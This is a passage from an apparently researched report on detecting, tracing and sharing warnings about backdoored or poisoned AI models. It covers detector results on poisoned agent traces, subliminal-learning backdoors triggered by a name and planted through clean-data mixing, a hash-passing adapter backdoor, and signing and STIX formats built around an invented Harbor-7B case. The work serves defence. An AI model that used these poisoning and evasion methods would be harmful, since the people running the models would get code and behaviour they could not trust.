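| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% (0.8%) | 0% (0.2%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0.4%) |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% (9.3%) | 7.8% (51.8%) | 6.6% (6.0%) | 20.8% (50.3%) |

Only AprielGuard's 69.3% detection rate looks useful, and even that would leave more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned examples in the data. When the researchers altered web traces directly, 225 were enough for the attack to start working. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged about half of the clean customer-service examples because they contained addresses and credit card numbers.

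*Watch the Weights*, a defence based on the weights, did no better in practice. It finds the directions in the weights that fine-tuning changed most, then flags any task whose activations align unusually with them. Boisvert and colleagues tested it on agents built from models that already had the backdoor. It caught all the malicious cases, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks. The researchers attribute these false alarms to the data they used to define normal behaviour, which differed from the test tasks. Better-matched data might help, but a company can't always get it.

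All these defences had to work without knowing what the attack looked like. Agents often have good reasons to send data to a server, so a single step seldom looks malicious. Somebody who had discovered the attack could share the address of the attacker's server, and recipients could search their traces for it. The warning should also name the web pages or tools that carried the hidden instructions, with dates. Recipients would need the original page code to check for these instructions, because hidden text does not appear in a screenshot.

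Coding agents face similar risks. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft post from 12 November (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can let an attacker run code on a victim's computer.

### Data with nothing to find

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that harmful training data can pass safety screening. Sometimes even a careful reader who knows the data is harmful would find nothing wrong with it.

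In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect of this kind called subliminal learning. They had a model that preferred owls write lists of numbers, then trained a second model on those lists. The second model came to prefer owls too, although the lists contained no references to owls. The effect depends on both models starting from the same base model.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used subliminal learning to create a backdoor. They told a Qwen model with eight billion weights to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only properly formatted lists, so the data contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, trained on these lists, never answered in German.

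The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and a model trained on 20 times as many poisoned lists answered in German at most 4% of the time.

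Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so the model has no reason to connect German with the name. The clean lists contain the same task without Michael or the German-speaking author, which leaves the name as the likelier cause. They describe the strength of the backdoor with a simple formula:

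L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the pull of the model's original behaviour. Clarke and colleagues use 50 and 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones,

L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03

With 100,000 closely matching clean examples,

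L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76

The formula reproduces the general pattern but doesn't explain every result. For example, a smaller Gemma model learned the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. One dataset contained examples of a model cheating on the scoring of simple tasks, under a system prompt that asked it to. After training on this data alone, the model gave misaligned answers under that prompt 6.7% of the time, close to the 4.3% before this training. When the cheating examples made up only 20% of the data and the rest were honest answers under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%.

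A company could therefore train a test model on a suspect dataset, find no backdoor, and still create one by mixing the dataset with its own clean data. A warning about such a dataset also has to specify the kind of clean data, the mixing proportions and the base model. In the German experiment, the model never answered in German when unrelated general instructions replaced all the clean number lists.

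Hashes of the 5,000 poisoned lists would still find exact copies, because two people would almost never produce the same ten random-looking numbers by chance. But the German-speaking model could write another 5,000 lists that matched none of the hashes. A search for "Michael" would find those, along with every harmless example that mentions the name. Removing the names from all the examples prevented the backdoor in every setting Clarke and colleagues tried. A recipient could do that without knowing which rows were poisoned, but would need to know that the trigger is a name.

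For data like this, the warning has to identify the source: which model wrote the examples, under what instructions, when, and who distributed them. The same applies to poisoned prose that somebody has rewritten and to web pages that changed before anyone saved them. A recipient can use such a warning only if it has records linking its training data to those sources.

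## What do signatures and provenance records add?

Signatures and provenance records help a company trace how far a compromise has spread. If every model came with a signed record of its parent models and training data, a company that learned of a poisoned dataset could quickly find every affected model it uses. Few published models have such records, and even a perfect record doesn't show that the data was clean or that the model behaves well.

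### How a developer signs a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for digitally signing models, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The standard works with several kinds of key. Signing Harbor-7B with Sigstore, a free signing service, takes four steps.

1. *List the files.* The signing program hashes every file in the model package and writes the hashes into a manifest. It can hash very large files in portions to save time.

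2. *Prove an identity.* The developer logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links the developer's account to a new public key, which others will use to check the signature. The certificate soon expires, and the matching secret key exists only in the computer's memory, so there is no long-term key to steal.

3. *Sign the manifest.* One signature covers the whole list. The program saves it in a separate file, so the model's own files stay the same.

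4. *Log the signature.* Sigstore records the signature, the certificate and the time in a public log. Anyone can check that nobody has changed earlier entries.

To check the model, a recipient confirms that the signature comes from the expected account and that the developer signed while the certificate was valid. The recipient then hashes the files and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. An edited chat template makes this check fail even if the weights are unchanged.

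When checking a signature, the recipient has to specify which account should have signed the model, because an attacker could republish Harbor-7B with a hidden program inside and validly sign it from their own account. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between the end of training and its release.

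NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signed all versions of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face. Its *Granite* page also advertises signing for the newer 4.2 models, although its *Signature verification* instructions call the feature experimental. Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models.

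### Attestations and bills of materials

A signed manifest shows who published Harbor-7B and that the files are intact, but not what went into the model. The developer can add that information in an attestation, a signed statement about how they made the model. CoSAI gives the general form: model X came from process P with inputs I, according to identity A.

Two standards from ordinary software are useful here. In-toto is a format that links a file's hash to facts about the file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies which facts a build record should contain, such as the source code and the service that built the software, and grades how well the build service protects the record. At Build Level 2, a hosted service builds the software and signs the record. At Level 3, the service must also stop builds from interfering with each other or reaching the signing key. A similar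 record for Harbor-7B would give the hashes of the training code, base model and dataset.

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of components. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, both cover AI. CycloneDX has a field for a model's ancestors and another for its datasets. SPDX 3.0 records relationships, so a model can be "trainedOn" a dataset and "descendantOf" another model. A shortened CycloneDX entry for the fine-tuned Harbor-7B might look like this:

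```
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "Harbor-7B-finetuned",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "Harbor-7B",
      "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "3f9a..."}]
    }]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "datasets": [{"type": "dataset", "name": "company-code"}]
    }
  }
}
```

The ancestor's hash matters more than its name, because a developer can release several versions under one name and the backdoor may be in only some of them.

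### How many models have usable records?

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. A tool, not the models' publishers, generated the bills of materials. It built each one from whatever information was on the model's page and scored it for completeness.

The average score was 54 out of 100, and the best was 68.7. Every model got full marks for the basic structure, which the tool can fill in by itself. But only 39% of the bills named a dataset, and just 211 contained a meaningful description of the model.

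The figures are lower when unpopular models are included. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.9 million Hugging Face models and found that 7.1% named a training dataset and 29.6% named a base model. Some of the other models have no base model, so the second figure doesn't measure how many derivatives lack a record. These tags are weaker evidence than a signed attestation because publishers fill them in themselves and usually give a name without a hash.

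### Tracing a poisoned dataset

Suppose the poisoned coding tasks behind Harbor-7B have reached four items, one of them a code editor that a company sells:

```
          Poisoned dataset
                 |
             Harbor-7B
             /       \
   Quantised copy   Fine-tuned copy
                         |
                    Code editor
```

Each item has a record with the hash of the item directly above it. A warning gives the hash of the dataset. The company searches its records for that hash and finds Harbor-7B. It then searches for Harbor-7B's hash and finds the two copies, and searches for the fine-tuned copy's hash and finds the editor. The company has found all four affected items without running a model, even though their hashes are unrelated.

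Without the record for the fine-tuned copy, the search finds only Harbor-7B and the quantised copy. The editor's record names the fine-tuned copy, but nothing connects that copy to Harbor-7B, so the company could wrongly conclude that its product is unaffected. A statistical lineage test might recover the link, but somebody would have to think to run it.

If Harbor-7B's own record is missing, a search for the dataset finds nothing. If the warning also gives Harbor-7B's hash, recipients could still find both copies and the editor. A sender should therefore list every affected item they know of, as well as the original source.

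Long chains break easily. If developers record each link 70% of the time, the chance that all three links between the dataset and the editor exist is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%

Provenance records also trace only backwards, from a model to the data and models it was built from. The company can trace its own editor back to the dataset, but the dataset's publisher can't list the private models that others have trained on it. Any model that is listed is only a candidate for testing, because a backdoor can fade in a derivative.

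Red Hat, a software company, traced an attack in this way in June 2026 after someone put malicious code into 32 of its packages. The company used its build and dependency records to confirm that none of its products contained a compromised version, according to *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026).

### Signed originals and quantised copies

Signatures often don't cover the file that people run. A developer signs the full-precision Harbor-7B, then a volunteer quantises it, which produces a new file that the developer's signature doesn't cover. The volunteer can sign the new file, but that shows only who made it. Someone who added a backdoor while quantising could sign the result just as easily, as Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*.

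An outsider could check the volunteer's file by quantising the signed original again and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai checked 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, and none recorded enough information to do this reliably. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them, but all 198 lacked a record of how the quantising program was built, and the GGUF format has no field for it.

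This matters because computers round differently. Take the sum 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 on a machine that keeps three significant digits. If it rounds after multiplying, it gets

5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01

If it multiplies and subtracts in one step and rounds only at the end, it gets

5.6088 − 5.60 = 0.0088

Differences like this can change how the program rounds a whole block of weights. With the same original model and the same version of the software, an Apple computer and a Linux PC produced different files in three of the four formats tested. If a sender publishes hashes of quantised copies of Harbor-7B, those hashes may therefore not match copies that volunteers made on other machines, even if everyone used the same settings.

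The problem looks fixable. One setting, chosen when building the program, made the two computers agree on all four formats, with no measurable loss of quality. Liu and Tsai also tried to reproduce eight files published by one volunteer. Using just the information on the model pages, they could reproduce only one. After they matched the build setting and the precision of each tensor, they reproduced seven exactly on the PC.

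Some of the inputs have to come from the volunteer. Many quantised models rely on calibration data, which measures how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text. When Liu and Tsai recalculated this data from the same model and text, the values differed slightly, and using the new values changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantised file. The volunteer therefore needs to publish the original calibration file and its hash.

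Even an exact match shows only that the volunteer quantised the original faithfully. Egashira and colleagues made models that looked harmless until they were quantised, and those models would pass this test.

### Withdrawing a signature

If the developer of Harbor-7B finds the backdoor after signing the model, the signature stays valid and its entry stays in the public log. *Security model* explains that Sigstore's certificates expire quickly so nobody has to revoke them. The short lifetime limits the damage from a stolen key, but doesn't help when a developer has properly signed a model that turns out to be compromised.

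Recipients therefore have to change what they accept. Sigstore's *Don't Panic*, a guide for packaged software, describes two ways to do this. If one item is bad, the recipient adds its hash to a blocklist. If an attacker has taken over a signing account, the recipient stops trusting that account. Investigators can then search the log for the account to find the hash and signing time of everything it has signed. A sender could include the suspicious hashes in a warning. Blocking the whole account also blocks legitimate models it signed before the attack, so recipients need to know when the attacker took over.

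NVIDIA's and IBM's instructions for checking a model don't include a step for finding out whether the publisher has withdrawn it. Someone who followed instructions like these to check the compromised Harbor-7B a day after the warning would still see "Verification succeeded".

Some signing services for other software let publishers revoke a signature. AWS's *Revoke signatures generated by Signer* explains that once a publisher revokes the signature on a container image (a packaged application), any attempt to deploy the image fails the signature check. AWS warns that revocation is irreversible.

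CoSAI's scheme allows signed claims about any property of a model, so a model publisher could sign a new statement that a particular version is compromised. Recipients' software would have to check for such statements, ideally each time it loads the model, because a check made only at download would miss any issued later.

### Valid provenance on malicious packages

The attack on Red Hat was part of a series named Miasma after the malware involved. On 1 June 2026, the attacker published 96 malicious versions of the 32 packages on npm, the main platform for sharing JavaScript code. These versions stole passwords and keys from people who installed them. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, puts the packages' combined downloads at about 80,000 a week.

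All 96 versions had valid SLSA provenance, and SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma: The Spreading Blight"* explains how. Red Hat had authorised npm to accept packages from its automated build system. Before accepting a package, npm checked its source repository and the name of the file containing the build instructions. The attacker had taken over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and used it to create temporary branches (separate versions of the code) with new build instructions under the old file name. The packages passed npm's checks, and npm's signature tool reported them as verified.

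The provenance was accurate, and for one package it recorded that the clean version came from the main branch and the malicious version from a temporary branch with a random-looking name. A recipient who accepted only packages built from the main branch would have rejected the malicious version. The branch names could also serve as indicators, because recipients can search their saved provenance records for them.

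An attack in May on TanStack, another JavaScript project, left less evidence. The attacker got malicious code into a legitimate build from the main branch, so the provenance named the right repository, branch and build instructions. According to the project behind the standard (SLSA, 2026), npm's provenance meets Level 2, not Level 3 as several reports said, and the isolation that Level 3 requires would have blocked this attack. The main clue was that the builds that published the malicious packages had ended in failure, which the provenance did not show.

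Attackers can also tamper with the source code itself. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes a later Miasma wave in which they added malicious files to a Microsoft repository, and GitHub disabled 73 of the company's repositories on 5 June. Software built from a repository compromised in this way could still have flawless provenance, even at Level 3.

The same could happen to a model. If an attacker swapped a poisoned dataset into Harbor-7B's training system, the attestation would correctly list the poisoned dataset's hash, and the developer's signature would be valid. The record would not stop the attack, but it would help to trace the model once somebody discovered that the dataset was poisoned.

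Das (2026), in a talk on 5 November at a conference run by the software security organisation OWASP, argued that signing does not examine the contents of the weights. Das built a 136-kilobyte adapter that fits between two layers of a Cisco security model and activates on a hidden phrase. Das made the backdoor as a demonstration and disclosed it to Cisco, which had not shipped it. Das says the adapter passes byte-for-byte hash comparison and every provenance check now in use. If the adapter arrives as a separate file, a check that rejects files not listed in the manifest should catch it. But if a publisher signs a package that already contains the adapter, all the hashes will match.

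Das recommends scanning the weights, monitoring which models a company loads, and signing a bill of materials that includes a hash of the model's structure. The hash should reveal an extra layer, but it may not help with Harbor-7B, where the attacker could have put the backdoor into existing weights without changing the structure.

### Proving what a model was trained on

An attestation is only as reliable as its signer. A dishonest developer could train Harbor-7B on one dataset and sign a record that names another. Researchers are working on evidence that does not require trusting the developer.

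One approach uses a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. If the hardware is secure, the developer can't train on one dataset and get a signed statement that it used another. Erfan and colleagues list several such systems. AICert links the training settings and dataset hashes to the finished model. Atlas uses similar hardware and a public log to record a model's history, and Laminator produces verifiable statements about a model's properties. AIBoMGen, a related system, generates a signed bill of materials during training.

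The developer has to set this up on suitable hardware before training starts. It can't prove anything about how an existing model, such as Harbor-7B, was originally trained.

The other approach, often called proof of training data, is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and records the data used in between. A verifier repeats the training between some of these copies and checks that it leads to the next copy each time. A saved copy of a model with seven billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 GB, so 1,000 copies take up 14 TB. The training software's data, which the verifier also needs, can add several times as much.

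Repeating the training is expensive as well. Suppose the developer secretly used different data in ten of the 1,000 stretches. If the verifier repeats 300 stretches chosen at random, the chance of missing all ten is about

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3%

Those are good odds, but the check takes 30% as much computation as the original training. If the developer cheated in only one stretch, the same check would miss it 70% of the time. One stretch could be enough, since each covers 2,000 of the two million examples in Harbor-7B's dataset, and only 300 examples in the whole dataset are poisoned.

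The verifier may also get slightly different weights even if the training was honest, because of the same kind of rounding differences that affect quantisation. The check then has to allow for small discrepancies, and a careful attacker might be able to hide a change among them.

Neither approach can show that the data was clean. If the developer of Harbor-7B downloaded the poisoned dataset in good faith, a perfect proof would confirm that the model was trained on exactly that dataset. The proof becomes useful once somebody finds the 300 poisoned examples, because other developers with similar proofs can tell which of their models used the same version of the data and which used an earlier, clean one.

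## How would a complete warning be written and passed on?

Much of a warning about a backdoored model fits into STIX, the usual format for sharing threat information. But STIX has no fields for the trigger, the test prompts or the test's error rates, so a sender would have to add those fields. No existing channel reaches everyone who might have the model. The AI sharing centre the US government announced in July 2025 appears not to have opened as of early December 2026. Senders also need a way to convince strangers that a warning is true, because a false one could ruin an honest developer.

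### The parts of a STIX record

The standards body OASIS maintains Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX). *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) defines a record as a set of text objects with links between them. One of its examples contains three objects: an indicator containing the SHA-256 hash of a file, a piece of malware called Poison Ivy, and a relationship stating that the indicator "indicates" the malware.

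A shortened record for the original Harbor-7B could look much the same:

```
[
  {
    "type": "indicator",
    "name": "Harbor-7B, original release",
    "pattern": "[file:hashes.'SHA-256' = '3f9a...']",
    "pattern_type": "stix",
    "valid_from": "2026-12-01T00:00:00Z",
    "confidence": 95
  },
  {
    "type": "relationship",
    "relationship_type": "indicates",
    "source_ref": "(ID of the indicator)",
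    "target_ref": "(ID of a description of the attack)"
  }
]
```

The pattern is the rule that a recipient's software applies. STIX has its own pattern language but also accepts others, including YARA, so a YARA rule for an altered chat template could be included unchanged.

Confidence is a number from 0 to 100 that shows how sure the sender is that the information is correct. It can't replace an error rate, because a sender may be almost certain that a test works as described even if the test wrongly flags one clean model in ten.

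An indicator can also have an expiry date, and without one it stays valid indefinitely. That suits a hash, because a backdoored file will always be backdoored. Test prompts go out of date, since a provider can filter the trigger and a developer can train on the published tasks. The sender should therefore put the hash and the test prompts in separate indicators, so that the prompts can expire while the hash stays valid.

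### Where a model does not fit

OASIS defines malware as malicious code, generally a program that somebody inserts into a system to do harm. The Windows program hidden in the Mir2k models fits that definition. Harbor-7B fits it less well, because its weights are numbers rather than code and its developer may not have known about the backdoor. An indicator can instead point to an attack pattern, which describes a method. Linking Harbor-7B to data poisoning would explain what happened without calling the model malware.

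Derivatives cause a similar problem. STIX can record that one piece of malware is a variant of another, but both have to be malware, so a volunteer who quantised Harbor-7B in good faith would appear to have published malware. STIX also has a "derived-from" relationship, but it is meant for information based on other information, not for models made from other models. The ancestors field in a CycloneDX bill of materials is a better place to record which model a derivative came from, and a STIX record can link to that file.

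The most serious gap is that STIX patterns cannot describe an experiment, such as a behavioural test in which the recipient sends 20 prompts and counts the missing permission checks. The patterns describe things a computer can observe, such as a file or a network connection. STIX does have a malware analysis object, which records the software and operating system the analyst used. This would help with a backdoor that works only on some machines. But the object gives the result as a category, with no fields for the number of hits or the false positive rate.

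### Two attempts to add AI to STIX

Kim and Kim of Kookmin University in South Korea proposed AI fields for STIX at a conference in December 2025. *A STIX Schema Design for Interoperable Feature Sharing Among AI Security Models* describes three options: adding a model's name and score to an indicator, creating a new object for the model, or attaching model details to an existing object such as a file.

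Kim and Kim's schema would not help much with a warning about Harbor-7B. The model it describes is the one that detects an attack, so the score applies to whatever that model analysed. The name and version fields would still be useful for a compromised model, but the schema has no fields for a trigger or a test. Kim and Kim left checking the schema against the standard to future work. All three options also seem to rely on ways of customising STIX that version 2.1 has deprecated.

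The other attempt is closer to what a sender needs. dogesec, which makes threat intelligence software, published a proof of concept for sharing malicious prompts. It adds an object called "ai-prompt" that contains only the text. A separate indicator gives the sender's interpretation, with a confidence of 85 and a label for the kind of manipulation, and links to a technique in MITRE ATLAS. The sender can therefore change the interpretation without changing the text.

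The same object could hold the trigger for Harbor-7B. The example from dogesec matches a prompt only if the whole text is identical, which would miss a long coding request containing the phrase. A pattern that looks for the phrase anywhere would work better:

```
[ai-prompt:value LIKE '%amber lantern%']
```

A company could use this pattern to search its logs, if it has any. dogesec points out that organisations rarely keep prompts as carefully as other security records. Searching logs also wouldn't test the model, and anyone who read the pattern would learn the trigger.

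### Adding the missing fields

The current way to add fields to STIX is to write an extension definition. OASIS's *STIX Extension Definition Policy Version 1.0* (2025) calls for a schema (a machine-readable list of the new fields and their types), documentation and examples. The creator can offer the extension to a public repository or keep it within a group of organisations that trust each other. A small group could therefore start using new fields for backdoored models without waiting for a new version of STIX.

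An extension for the Harbor-7B test might contain this:

```
"extensions": {
  "extension-definition--...": {
    "extension_type": "property-extension",
    "test_file": "harbor-battery-1",
    "triggered_prompts": 20,
    "flag_at_hits": 3,
    "clean_models_tested": 60,
    "clean_models_flagged": 0
  }
}
```

Recipients may ignore extensions, and the standard checking software accepts unknown ones by default. A company's system could therefore load the hash and skip the test without alerting anyone. The sender should repeat the essential points in the ordinary description field, where a person can read them.

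### A complete record for Harbor-7B

The model, dates and results in this record are invented. "No" in the last column means no current standard appears to define the field.

| Field | Entry | Standard field? |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | Original release (SHA-256 3f9a...), one quantised copy (b71c...), one fine-tuned copy (e05d...) | Yes, STIX |
| Component hashes | Hashes of individual tensors, leaving out any that clean models share. The chat template is unaltered | No |
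| Other derivatives | Tensor hashes for nine GGUF formats. For fine-tuned models, a lineage test against a copy the sender has kept, with a threshold of p = 0.001 | No |
| Source of the compromise | 300 rows in a public collection of two million coding tasks, with a hash for each row | Partly. CycloneDX can name the dataset but not the poisoned rows |
| Target behaviour | Leaves out permission checks in code that opens files | Only as free text |
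| Trigger | A fixed phrase. Defenders can request it from the sender | No |
| Test and threshold | 20 coding tasks with the trigger and the same 20 with a control phrase. Flag at three or more hits with the trigger, if the controls show far fewer | No |
| Measured error rates | Flagged 0 of 60 clean coding models. Flagged the original and the fine-tuned copy in 20 of 20 runs each | No |
| Evidence | Answers and scores from every run, the 300 rows, and results from a second laboratory | Partly. STIX can link to documents |
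| Confidence | 95 for the behaviour, 70 for the dataset as its source, no claim about who was responsible | Yes, STIX |
| Handling label | TLP:CLEAR for this version, TLP:AMBER+STRICT for the version with the trigger and prompts | Yes, Traffic Light Protocol |
| Remedy | Stop using the model for code that needs permission checks, and recheck code it has already written | Yes, STIX |
| Expiry date | None for the hashes. 1 June 2027 for the test | Yes, STIX |

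The record includes the number of clean models tested as well as the result, because zero false alarms among 60 models is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5%. Each claim has its own confidence figure because the evidence differs. Repeated tests show the behaviour directly, while the link to the dataset depends on how the developer trained the model.

The handling labels come from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of rules for sharing sensitive information. TLP:RED is for the named recipients only. TLP:AMBER+STRICT lets recipients share within their organisation, and TLP:AMBER also lets them tell clients who need to know. TLP:GREEN covers a wider community of defenders, and TLP:CLEAR allows publication. Under TLP:AMBER, a cloud company could give the Harbor-7B trigger to customers who ran the model, so TLP:AMBER+STRICT is safer.

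These labels rely on trust, because nothing stops a recipient from copying the text elsewhere. STIX can label a single field differently from the rest, but two separate files are safer because some software may ignore that label. STIX 2.1 has only the older TLP labels built in, and OASIS treats TLP 2.0, which introduced AMBER+STRICT, as an extension.

### Where could the sender send it?

Each of the main channels accepts only part of the record or reaches only some of the people affected:

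| Channel | What it accepts | Who sees it | Main gap for Harbor-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model platforms | Reports about a repository or file | Visitors to that platform | Existing downloads and copies on other platforms |
| CVE | A flaw in a named product, with affected versions | Everyone | No place for the trigger or the test |
| AVID | Short descriptions of AI flaws and incidents | Everyone | Few entries, and little that a scanner could use |
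| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques and case studies, and incident reports through a separate scheme | Everyone for techniques, members for incidents | The public part does not list compromised models |
| MISP | Hashes, addresses, YARA rules and custom objects | Groups that the sender chooses | Recipients need access to a MISP server |
| Information-sharing centres | Incident reports and indicators from members | Members | Small firms and volunteers are often outside |

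A platform can act fastest, because it can disable the repository and stop new downloads. But its warning stays on that platform, and one of the models Malspark found on Hugging Face was also on Ollama.

CVE is the public numbering system for security flaws in software. A planted backdoor can get a number, as the one hidden in the compression tool XZ Utils in 2024 did (CVE-2024-3094). It is less clear whether a backdoor in a model's weights would qualify. A number would help by giving everyone the same name for the problem when copies of Harbor-7B circulate under a dozen names.

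The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) has categories for compromised models and data poisoning, but it is small. Krawczyk and colleagues found only two reports from 2025, so a warning posted there would probably reach few people. They also note that AI, unlike ordinary software, has no widely accepted standard for classifying weaknesses.

ATLAS describes how an attack works and gives it a standard name that a STIX record can use. MITRE also runs an incident-sharing scheme that passes anonymised reports to trusted organisations. Anonymity can protect the victim, but the report has to keep the model's name and hashes so that recipients can check whether they have the model.

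A related MITRE catalogue, D3FEND, connects attack techniques to defences through the files and other objects involved, which it calls artifacts. MITRE's *AI Artifacts* page covers models and data that contain malware or malicious commands. As of August 2026, MITRE had defined no artifacts on the page and was inviting readers to contribute some. The technique described there covers pickle files and bundled scripts, but not backdoors trained into the weights.

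MISP is free software that organisations use to exchange threat information, and it probably comes closest to accepting the whole record. Senders can create their own object types, attach TLP labels and choose who receives each entry. Like a STIX extension, a custom object is useful only if recipients have software that can process it.

### Plans for an AI sharing centre

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) collects warnings from member organisations in one industry, such as banking or healthcare, and passes them to the other members. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information on AI security threats "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors".

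Banerjee and Aarne argue that this version would serve companies that use AI in critical infrastructure, but not the companies that develop it. The centre they propose would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, along with four cloud companies and US security agencies. The agencies would provide profiles of attackers and alerts about operations in progress, and the companies would report incidents and new methods of attack. The centre would cover attacks on training data and models as well as ordinary break-ins.

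The two plans may be more alike than this suggests. In February 2026, Cybersecurity Dive described the government's centre as one for the AI industry, in which AI companies would probably share information about threats. The Action Plan does not make clear who could join.

Neither plan in its current form suits Harbor-7B well. The members that Banerjee and Aarne list do not include Hugging Face, university laboratories or the many small companies that run downloaded models. A warning about a popular open model would have to reach all of them.

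In February, the US government had no date for opening its AI information-sharing centre. Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency CISA, said a "pre-decisional memo" was under discussion, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He also wanted to avoid duplicating groups that companies already run.

Other groups have appeared since then, but with different purposes. In July, the White House brought together AI developers and providers of essential services to share software flaws found by AI (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026), which are different from backdoors in the AI models themselves. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers an August report recommending that CISA lead on protecting AI companies. In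 November, Geller found CISA missing from public discussions of the government's AI task force (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

In January 2025, CISA published a playbook that sets out a voluntary process for sharing information about AI security (CISA, 2025). Some leading AI developers also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Banerjee and Aarne see this as a sign that the companies want to cooperate, but say the arrangement lacks government participation and legal protection.

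The most promising proposal for Harbor-7B is probably the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). More than 120 technology organisations published the plan on 4 August (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Organisations would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and SAFE would promptly notify anyone affected. It could also publish reusable tests and detection rules, including a set of test prompts. No single vendor could control its findings. In August the plan was still a draft, and its backers were asking for outside contributions.

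Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that the existing system for reporting flaws does not suit AI agents, whose failures often have "no signature to match and no fix to deploy". The system suits a backdoored model like Harbor-7B better, because the model's files have hashes, its behaviour is regular enough to measure, and a company can stop using it.

### Legal risks of sharing

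Companies may hesitate to send a warning if it could lead to a lawsuit. A 2015 US law protects them from some kinds of liability when they share threat information, but under a temporary extension that protection lasts only until 11 December 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want it to last through 2035. *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that a long-term renewal had stalled in the Senate in October because Rand Paul, a committee chairman, insisted on adding a provision about speech.

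Even a renewal might leave gaps. Competing companies that exchange sensitive information risk violating antitrust law, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that the current exemptions may not cover information about attacks such as data poisoning. They want the government to state explicitly that AI developers may share it.

Threat discussions between industry and government have also lost some legal protection. The Department of Homeland Security has set up a new council, ANCHOR-CI, to replace the one that hosted them. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* notes that ANCHOR-CI lacks the old council's liability protection for participants. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, said executives had relied on this protection to speak candidly.

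### Mistaken and malicious accusations

A company could badly damage a rival by claiming that the rival's model has a backdoor. It might download the rival's clean model, train a backdoor into it, upload the result under a similar name and announce the discovery. All tests of the uploaded model would confirm the backdoor, because it would be real.

Hashes and signatures can expose this trick. If the rival signed its original release, anyone can check that the signature does not match the file in the warning. A warning should therefore state where the sender got the file and whether the developer's signature matches it. These details also protect the sender if a guilty developer replaces the file with a clean one and denies the backdoor.

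An honest sender can be wrong too. Suppose a researcher tries 5,000 phrases on a clean model, with 20 coding tasks for each. If 0.1% of phrases reach three missing checks by chance, then

5,000 × 0.001 = 5 phrases

would look like triggers. A researcher who reported only those five would have what appeared to be strong evidence. The effect would almost certainly disappear when somebody tested the same phrases on new tasks.

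An independent laboratory could check the Harbor-7B warning in four steps:

1. Download the model from the platform, or get a copy from someone other than the sender, and confirm the hash.
2. Write 20 new coding tasks and run each one with the trigger and with the control phrase.
3. Mix up the answers and have somebody score them without knowing which phrase was in the prompt.
4. Repeat the test on a clean relative of the model, if there is one.

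The laboratory should find about 18 missing checks with the trigger and perhaps none without it. If it does, it can record its agreement in a STIX opinion object. If it finds nothing, the sender should mark the warning as revoked and tell everyone who received it.

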